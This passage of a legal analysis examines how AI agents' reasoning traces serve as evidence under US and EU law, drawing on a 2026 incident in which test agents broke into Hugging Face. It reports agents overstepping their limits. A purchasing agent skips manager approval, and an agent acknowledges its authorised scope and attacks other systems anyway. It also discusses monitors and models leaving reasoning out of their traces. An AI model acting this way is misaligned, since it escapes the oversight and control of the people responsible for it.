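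The gap may still count against a company when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. The memorandum allows them to give credit for a programme that failed to prevent misconduct. According to a passage Smalley quotes, detecting misconduct "can strongly support" a finding that the programme worked if the detection leads to timely repair and self-reporting. A company needs monitoring to detect the misconduct and records to prove that it did. In the announcement by the Department of Justice (2026), the task force's co-chair Stephen Weiss also urged companies to limit agents' authority and "monitor impact in real time".

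### Whose knowledge a trace can prove

If a purchasing clerk had written "No manager online before 08:00. No approval needed, so order now," a court could normally treat the clerk's knowledge as the company's, because US law attributes to an employer much of what its employees know about their work. This rule does not fit a model, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law on which courts often rely, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. On that view, the agent's stated intention does not count as anyone's state of mind, and a prosecutor would have to find a person who shared it. The agent's instructions might be more useful evidence, because a manager who had told it to keep orders below the approval limit would personally have had the intention.

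Intention matters less in a contract dispute. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what it did. The manufacturer would probably have to pay for its brackets whatever the agent's reasoning was.

A trace becomes evidence about people once people read it, or decide not to. Suppose the manufacturer runs a monitor over its agent's traces, and a supplier later sues over a series of orders like this one:

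| What the manufacturer's files show | What the supplier could argue |
|---|---|
| The remark is in a stored trace that nobody read. | The manufacturer could have found out. |
| The monitor flagged the remark, but nobody opened the alert. | It should have known. |
| A manager read the remark and closed the alert. | It knew of the risk. |
| The manager closed nine similar alerts over a month and changed nothing. | It knew and accepted the risk. |
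| The manager had the monitor switched off to stop the alerts. | It deliberately avoided finding out. |

Negligence claims often succeed by showing what a company should have known, so even an alert that nobody opened could count against it. But many criminal offences require actual knowledge, and the law is unsettled on whether a company knows something that only its monitoring software has detected.

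The last row of the table comes closest to wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that never bought a monitor would rarely meet that definition, but one that removed a monitor because its alerts were embarrassing might. A company that chose zero data retention for the same reason might also meet it, if its emails showed that motive.

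Knowledge in a large company is often divided among different people. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that a bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been wary of that approach, but a claimant might apply it to OpenAI's account of the weeks before the July attack. The staff who responded to the June alert knew that agents had found a route into OpenAI's network, even if the leaders who restarted the tests in July did not. Under the court's approach, OpenAI would have known about the route before the restart.

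A company can reply that a single flag hardly amounts to knowledge of misconduct. The hypothetical monitor discussed earlier, for example, was right about only 1.6% of the runs it flagged. That reply is reasonable for alerts nobody has investigated, but much weaker once somebody has read the remark about the absent manager in the trace.

A company learns things through monitoring, but anyone who wants to prove later what it knew will need records. If the provider deletes each trace after the monitor has read it, the manufacturer may be left with only the alert, "order close to limit, medium severity". The supplier could then not show that the manager had ignored something alarming, nor could the manufacturer show that the remark had looked harmless.

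### Records as proof of reasonable care

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and traces can help to show that it did take care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a comparison. A precaution is required if:

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Courts rarely calculate this literally, but it is useful for thinking about how much monitoring a company owes to others. The invented monitor flagged about 5,080 of a million runs, including 80 of the 100 bad ones. Suppose reviewers cost $100 an hour, take five minutes per run and always act in time, and a bad run causes an average loss of $3,000.

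| Precaution | Cost of review | Bad runs found | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the flagged runs | About $42,000 | 80 | $240,000 |
| Also read all the others | About $8.3 million more | 20 more | $60,000 more |

A company that ignored the flags would have difficulty defending itself, because reading them costs far less than the harm it prevents. A claimant could not reasonably expect the company to read everything else unless the stakes were higher. If each bad run caused a loss of $500,000, the 20 that the monitor missed would cost $10 million, and it would be worth reading every run. An agent that can do that much damage probably should not be acting without approval.

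To make this argument in court, the manufacturer would need its own figures, so it would have to keep the alerts and the reviewers' decisions and reasons. A file showing that a manager read the remark, cancelled the order and lowered the agent's spending limit would be good evidence of care, even though it would also prove that the manager knew about the problem. Blanche's memorandum offers credit for this conduct.

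A cautious lawyer might still advise a client to monitor less, since every alert is potential proof of notice. That makes some sense where liability depends on actual knowledge, but it is poor advice for negligence, because a claimant can argue that a reasonable company would have looked. A company that collects thousands of alerts and employs nobody to read them is probably in the weakest position, because it has created evidence of notice without gaining any protection.

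The amount of care needed also depends on the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that the model often writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessor did. A customer that relied only on trace monitoring after that disclosure would struggle to claim it had not been warned.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed AI models without necessary safeguards and misled the public (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). The suit targets the company's safety claims, among other things (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), and seeks changes to its conduct (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes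 after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The dispute over the July attack depends largely on whether OpenAI could have foreseen it. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta, who began investigating after the attack, now calls it "entirely foreseeable". Wells says the state's reasons are that OpenAI's testing of its models was flawed and lacked proper oversight. Bonta also said that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". That number would be strong evidence that OpenAI had notice if many of the other 79 came first and also involved agents escaping their tests, but much weaker evidence if most were minor or came later.

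Public nuisance means an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares, such as health or safety. In California's lead paint case, the courts held three companies liable because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. If the court takes a similar approach here, the state will need to show what OpenAI knew before 11 July and what it did afterwards.

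OpenAI's published account of the warnings it received in May and June could supply much of that evidence. The warnings came from staff and security software, so the state could use them to prove that OpenAI had notice without quoting any reasoning traces.

The traces from training are weaker proof of notice, because OpenAI searched them for misconduct only after the attack. They show what the company could have known. The state could combine them with the fact that OpenAI already ran trace monitors on much of its other work but not on these tests, which makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that monitoring was unavailable or too expensive. This argument fits Bonta's complaint about missing "safeguards and monitoring", which Bonk (2026) quotes in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

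The state would also have to show that monitoring would have made a difference. OpenAI's estimate that its present system would have caught the activity in time supports the state, so the company may try to exclude the estimate from evidence. California law, like federal law, generally bars a claimant from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies are not punished for making repairs. But courts often treat an analysis of what went wrong differently from the repair, and OpenAI published its analysis voluntarily.

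Wells reports that OpenAI responded to the suit by saying it had improved safety since the summer. That is more relevant to what the court should order than to whether the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI could argue that the attack was not foreseeable because the earlier incidents were much milder than an attack on another company by about 700 agents, and because nobody could have predicted the agents' interest in a scorer that did not exist. The second argument may not help much, since a defendant usually needs to foresee only the general kind of harm, and agents breaking into computers is a kind of harm one might expect from a test of that ability.

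Blaming the agents is unlikely to work as a defense. A California statute that took effect in January 2026 bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. Wells quotes Bonta as saying at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

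The traces from July could therefore help either side. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could cite this to show that its instructions were clear. The state could reply that the agent understood the limit and ignored it, so OpenAI should not have relied on instructions in a test with its usual safeguards switched off.

### Putting a trace before a court

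It is unclear whether any US court has yet admitted, excluded or weighed a model's reasoning trace, but a judge would probably start from the rules for other machine-generated records. Federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence. California's case is in state court, where the California Evidence Code applies, but the two sets of rules are similar on the main points.

Whoever offers a trace as evidence must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim. This standard is easy to meet. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 allows a party to authenticate a system's output by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Since 2017, Rule 902 has also allowed a qualified person to certify machine records in writing, so an engineer need not always appear in court. An anchored hash would help rebut a claim that somebody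 had rewritten the file.

An engineer at the model's provider could certify that a trace is accurate in the sense that the file contains exactly what the model wrote at 02:14, but no engineer could honestly certify that the text accurately describes the computation behind the order. A careful party would claim only the first kind of accuracy, and would say whether the file is the raw trace or a summary by another model.

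The next possible objection is hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it says. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. But the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so output that a machine generates by itself is usually not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed at a set of coordinates was not hearsay. California's Supreme Court reached a similar result for red-light cameras in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014).

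By the same reasoning, a trace is probably not hearsay either, but only because no person wrote it. A map marker or a photograph conveys narrow information by a fixed method, while a trace contains prose about events and motives. That prose can be mistaken, incomplete or self-serving, much like the human statements that the hearsay rule exists to control, so the rule fits traces badly. If a trace repeats something a person said, such as a line from the supplier's email, a court would have to consider that line separately.

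Hearsay is not an issue when a party uses the trace only to prove notice. If the supplier wants to show that a manager read the words "No manager online", it does not matter whether the words were true. This may be the easiest way to use a trace in court, since it also avoids the question of faithfulness. The supplier would need the alert and the access records to prove that the manager read the trace.

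Using the trace to prove why the agent acted is much harder. A federal judge can exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value, and a trace that reads like a confession could mislead jurors. The judge could instead admit the trace and let experts explain how often such traces leave things out. Rule 702 requires the party offering an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The licensing statement that Li and colleagues propose would be a good starting point because it separates what tests have supported from what the expert is assuming. The opposing side cannot cross-examine the model, but it could rerun the task if it had access to the same version, as the UK AI Security Institute did after its own incident.

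A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would extend the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if that evidence would count as expert opinion coming from a human witness. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The rule would probably not cover a trace offered only to show what the agent wrote, but it would probably cover a monitor's verdict that a run was deceptive and GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the motives of 100 agents in the July attack. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check that classification, so a party relying on it would have trouble showing that the method was reliable.

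The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025, although the Justice Department's representative on the drafting committee had voted against publishing it. The judiciary took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force and, under the normal timetable, could not take effect before December 2027. It would not bind the state court hearing California's case.

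## European Union logging duties, product liability and data protection

In the United States, whether a company should have kept a trace mostly becomes an issue after something has gone wrong. European Union law settles part of this question in advance, although none of the laws discussed here mentions reasoning traces. The AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, requires companies to log what certain systems do, and a new directive on defective products penalises defendants who withhold evidence. But data protection law limits how long a company may keep personal information.

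### What the AI Act requires companies to log

The logging duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as some AI built into regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. The purchasing agent that ordered the brackets probably would not be, so the Act would not require the manufacturer to keep a log.

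Article 12 of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the seller and the user need to monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems (for example, face recognition in a crowd). Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

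Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Cobalt says that systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes substantially, a threshold the amendments do not define.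 A vendor that replaces the model behind its recruitment agent every few months therefore can't be sure whether the duties apply to that agent.

### Whether a reasoning trace is a log

A trace can contain the kind of information Article 12 is meant to reveal. If a recruitment agent writes "Two-year gap in employment, probably illness, rank lower" in its trace, that sentence shows a risk of discrimination that the application and the final ranking might not. The system also generates the sentence automatically, like any other log entry.

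But the article is about events, and its one list of minimum contents includes only things an outsider could observe. On a narrow reading, the log would have to record that the agent reasoned for nine seconds before ranking the applicant, but not what it wrote. The better reading is probably that a trace does not automatically count as a log, but a provider must record some of the reasoning if nothing else in the log would reveal the risk. Courts are unlikely to decide the point soon, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

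Even a broad reading would leave a gap, because both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the recruitment software runs on another company's model, the software company and the employer may have only a summary or an encrypted copy of the reasoning trace. The model's developer has the raw trace, but Article 19 binds providers of high-risk systems, and the developer of a general-purpose model does not become such a provider merely because another company builds recruitment software on it.

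Companies usually look to technical standards for details that a law leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standards project on AI system logging, also covers event logging, so it has the same ambiguity. Sharif's draft format for agent logs makes even a hash of the reasoning optional. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, says current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that these action logs are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from confusion over who delegated a task or who was supposed to check it. It proposes a better record of the interaction rather than of the model's reasoning.

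### Claims for defective products

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products. A correction in May 2026 changed the date in the new directive from 9 December to 8 December.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product, and a model inside a larger product can be a component. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of private data. Neither the manufacturer in the bracket case, which lost only money, nor Hugging Face could claim under the directive.

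Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a manager's knowledge, which is very important in a US negligence case, is largely irrelevant here.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants who must prove fault, including by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems, but the Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such legislation since the summer's incidents, and a debate about who should be responsible when a system causes harm during testing.

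Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, claimants generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and a claimant who still lost out might be able to sue the state. The national laws should be much alike, since the directive forbids both stricter and looser rules on most points. One exception is that states may, in some circumstances, remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

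### One injury, and three states of the evidence

Suppose that in 2027 a company sells an agent that manages household energy. One night the agent heats a hot-water tank to 75°C to use cheap electricity. A valve that should mix in cold water has failed, and the next morning a resident is badly scalded in the shower. The agent's trace reads: "Cheap rate ends 05:00. Heat tank to 75. No reading from mixing valve, assume it works."

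To get the trace, the resident must first give the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her hospital records and the temperature history in the company's app would probably be enough. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees the document, and can require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form.

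If the company kept the trace, it has to hand it over. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The remark about the valve would help the resident a great deal. She would not need to show that the trace was faithful, because the action log should confirm that the agent heated the tank without a reading from the valve, whatever its reason for doing so. A trace showing that the valve had falsely signalled that it was working could help the company, which might then argue that its agent was as safe as anyone could expect. Blaming the valve's maker would not be enough, because a third party's contribution does not reduce the company's liability for a defect in its own product.

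If the company never stored the trace, the presumption for withholding evidence probably does not apply. That presumption depends on a failure to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the software discarded the trace at 02:00. The directive does not oblige companies to create or keep records. The resident has other routes, however, so keeping nothing may not protect the company. She could argue that scalding water from an ordinary shower is an obvious malfunction, which alone creates a presumption of defect. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that what she alleges is likely. The missing trace would help her show that difficulty. The company could try to rebut either presumption, but it would have discarded some of its best evidence.

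Breaking a mandatory safety rule can also create a presumption of defect if the rule was meant to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The resident could try this argument if the agent were a high-risk system and the company had kept no logs, but it is uncertain whether a record-keeping rule is meant to protect against scalding.

In the last version, the company has only a summary, "Heated water tank during cheap-rate hours," which is accurate but leaves out the valve. The company meets its duty by disclosing that summary. If it also had the raw trace and handed over only the summary, it would risk the presumption. The hardest case is an encrypted copy that only the model's developer can read, because it is unclear whether such a file is at the company's disposal.

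The resident could also sue the developer and ask the court to order disclosure of the raw trace. She would have to argue that the model was a defective component that made the whole product defective. That may be difficult if the energy company never told the model that a missing valve reading was dangerous.

Time may defeat her before any of this matters. The minimum period for logs is short compared with the periods for bringing a claim:

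| Rule | Period |
|---|---|
| Keeping the logs of a high-risk system under the AI Act | At least 6 months |
| Starting a product claim, once the claimant knows or should know of the damage, the defect and whom to sue | 3 years |
| Final limit for a product claim, counted from when the product went on the market or into service | 10 years |
| Final limit where an injury was slow to appear | 25 years |

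A company that deletes its logs after six months could comply with the AI Act and still have no logs to disclose if someone brings a claim in the second year.

### How long a company may keep a trace

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a trace that contains information about an identifiable person. A recruitment agent's traces nearly always do. Even the purchasing agent's remark that no manager was online might count as such information if the company has only one night manager. Under the principle of data minimisation, a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Under the principle of storage limitation, it may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires, but the GDPR doesn't set a number of months.

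The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The German site datenschutz-notizen nevertheless calls the minimum a "legal baseline" for retention periods, because a company can point to a statutory duty to keep logs. If a trace is not a log, the company would need another justification, such as a legitimate interest in detecting misconduct or defending itself in court, and would have to show that it needs that particular text for as long as it keeps it. A narrow reading of "logs" therefore frees companies from having to keep traces but also makes it harder for them to keep traces voluntarily.

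Data minimisation is easier for an action log than for a reasoning trace. A log's designer can leave out a field for health, but nobody decides in advance what a model will write in its trace. The recruitment agent's guess about illness, for example, is health information that the applicant may never have supplied.

It is safer to let the model write freely, then restrict who can read the raw trace, remove personal details from any copies that circulate and delete the original as soon as its purpose has ended. A developer who instead penalises personal details in the trace is applying the training pressure that Baker and colleagues warn against, and the model may go on using the details without mentioning them. A well-meant instruction in the prompt can have a similar effect, as Duzan and Cooper Stickland found with job applicants.

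People can also ask a company to erase their data. The company may refuse if it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it for a legal claim. The exception for legal claims is reasonable for a trace connected with a complaint, but a poor basis for keeping every trace for ten years in case somebody sues. If a company must erase a passage, it can delete the text from a suitably designed tamper-evident log without breaking the log's chain of hashes.

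If a company no longer needs a reasoning trace but a rejected applicant needs it for a legal claim, the GDPR lets her ask the company to stop using the trace and keep it for her. She has to ask before the company deletes it, and she may not know that it exists.

### Explaining an automated decision

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that are made without real human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, read this category broadly in 2023. It held that an automated credit score counts as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

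In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise and intelligible explanation.

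The words "actually applied" do require faithfulness in one sense, because an explanation taken from an unfaithful trace would describe principles that the system did not apply. A company that relied on traces like those in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment, which almost never gave the patient's sex as a reason, would leave out personal data that had affected the decision.

But the ruling requires a faithful explanation, which is different from a faithful trace. A company could accurately describe a simple scoring formula without any trace, and a faithful trace could run to thousands of words that no customer would understand. The Court also suggests telling people how much different personal data would have changed the result. For a recruitment agent, the company could rerun the application 100 times with the employment gap and 100 times without it, then compare the rankings. Guan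 and colleagues' intervention tests produce the same kind of evidence, which does not depend on what the model wrote. As with reruns of the bracket order, the company would need to have kept the inputs and access to the same model. The inputs and model access may be more useful than the trace for this purpose, though the inputs contain personal data too.

A company cannot refuse such a request just by claiming trade secrecy. It must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. A national law that always put trade secrets first would be unlawful. Developers that hide raw reasoning to stop competitors from copying it could still win, depending on the facts of the case.

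An applicant may be able to get the text more directly, by requesting her personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and an agent's written comments on an applicant are hard to distinguish from those. People are entitled to a copy of their personal data, subject to the rights of others. In a 2023 case, the Court required that copy to be a faithful reproduction, so a summary might not be enough if the company also has the raw trace. The applicant would then receive what the agent wrote about her, whether or not it explains the ranking.

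### The exemption for testing before release

The traces that investigators read after the July attack came from tests, where EU duties are weakest. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, that this exclusion probably put the attack outside the Act's reporting rules.

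Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Küsters reads the duty as covering only models already on the market, and OpenAI had not released the research model that ran most of the agents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, finds the same gap in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

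Others think the Act may also cover models used internally. MLex (2026) reports that the Commission thinks internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that the Commission will assess each incident separately. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the law. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad.

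The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That describes a planned trial much better than an escape, even one that involved Hugging Face's real servers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. That is a sensible aim, but the Act's text does not clearly achieve it.

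The most straightforward reply is that some of the agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and not on the unreleased model, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The exemption ends once a model goes on the market, so it would not naturally cover tests of a released one. Sol accounted for at most about 5% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI could argue that a version without its usual safeguards was not the product it sold. Still, this reply does not depend on stretching the meaning of "market" or "testing". It would not apply if every agent in the next incident ran on an unreleased model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that the July attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

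OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. It has since filed a report on another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which duty that report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

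A company that reports voluntarily can choose what to include. The AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. If the exemption applies, OpenAI would have grounds to resist a demand for traces from the tests.

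Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents that occur in pre-release tests, through the code of practice, new guidance or a separate mechanism. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. The comparison is apt because developers run their most dangerous evaluations before release, often with safeguards switched off, and those runs produce the traces an investigator would most want.

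The Product Liability Directive has a similar gap. Manufacturers are not liable under it if they prove that they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means its first commercial use within the Union. If an unreleased model escaped from a test in California and wiped a Belgian family's photographs, the family could have the complete trace and still have no claim under the directive. They would have to rely on national law and, in most cases, prove that the developer was at fault.

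## The dispute over OpenAI's stored logs and how long to keep traces

A right to see a trace is of little use if the company deletes the trace before anyone asks for it. A federal court in New York has been dealing with this problem since January 2025 in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which news publishers want ChatGPT's stored conversations as evidence. The case concerns chats, but a dispute over agents' reasoning traces would raise many of the same questions.

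### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. A dozen similar cases from publishers and authors are now before one judge, Sidney Stein (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). One question is how often ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' articles. The chat logs contain the evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, often at users' request.

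In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to stop the deletions. She declined to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May the company had not said whether it would. *Order* (Wang, 2025) then directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion.

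OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days. She thought it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate or whether the missing chats would bias a sample, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. In a further filing, OpenAI called the order an "unprecedented" privacy violation. Stein upheld the order on 26 June.

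The order lasted about four and a half months. In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty as of 26 September. According to Maatman and colleagues, OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and keep preserving data from certain listed accounts. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the Times was still demanding a set of user data from April to September.

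### The sample of 20 million conversations

The two sides also had to agree on how many of the surviving chats the publishers could examine. OpenAI compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. OpenAI would have to decompress billions of chats to find every one that mentions the Times. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million and finally accepted OpenAI's figure of 20 million.

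In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI offered to search it and hand over only the relevant chats. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200 chats, were relevant to their claims. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing names and account numbers does not make a conversation about somebody's finances or immigration status any less private. It also complained that Wang had protected the Times's chat logs while ordering the release of strangers' chats.

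Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. She reasoned that chats reproducing articles were relevant to the publishers' claims and that other chats were relevant to OpenAI's defence. Stein affirmed her orders in January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

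Her reasoning would apply equally to agents. A file of 1,200 matching chats could prove that ChatGPT had copied articles, but it could not show how often that happened.

### Whether the orders covered reasoning

Wang's preservation order does not mention reasoning traces. The publishers had requested "user queries paired with responses", and OpenAI describes each conversation as a set of prompt-output pairs. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so at most the last three of those 24 months could include reasoning traces.

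The preservation order is harder to interpret, because it applied in the summer of 2025, when ChatGPT's reasoning models were in wide use. If OpenAI stored a trace in the same log as the answer, the order's phrase "all output log data" could literally include it. But the dispute was about text that reached users, and OpenAI did not show them raw traces. An outsider might not be able to tell from the logs whether they included traces. According to the publishers, OpenAI said it had no documentation explaining what every field in its conversation logs meant.

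Anyone who wants reasoning traces in a lawsuit should therefore ask for them by name and say whether they want the raw trace, the summary or the encrypted copy.

### How reliable the sample is

OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, and postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

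In July the publishers filed a new motion for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say that more than a million of the chats chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and that the company substituted others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 chats because of what it called a processing error. The publishers' expert thinks the resulting sample contains too few of the chats in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web.

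The publishers also allege that OpenAI misled the court about how hard its logs were to search. They say that by June 2023 it had a set of 78 million conversations with personal details already removed. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In August it told the court that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practice in a hard-fought case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

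OpenAI itself now relies on the sample. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October brief in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The publishers' motion had asked the court to forbid this use of the sample.

The substitutions could have affected the count of reproduced articles, but reproduction could still be very rare. If the million lost chats were 20 times as likely as the rest to reproduce an article, the original sample would have contained about 47 reproductions instead of 24. The chats that were never eligible for the sample are a bigger unknown. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes temporary and deleted chats, and people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be more likely than other users to delete the conversation. Analyzing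 the surviving chats cannot establish how often that happened.

### When the duty to keep evidence begins

US law generally requires a company to preserve evidence only once it has notice that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or should know that it may be relevant to a future one. The company must then suspend routine deletion of that material, which lawyers call a litigation hold. The publishers argue that OpenAI's duty began no later than December 2023, when the Times sued.

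Until a company expects to be sued, routine deletion is usually lawful unless another law requires it to keep the records, as in banking. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court observed that managers do nothing wrong, in ordinary circumstances, by telling staff to follow a valid document retention policy. A company can't avoid the duty to preserve records by shortening its schedule because it expects a lawsuit, since that expectation starts the duty.

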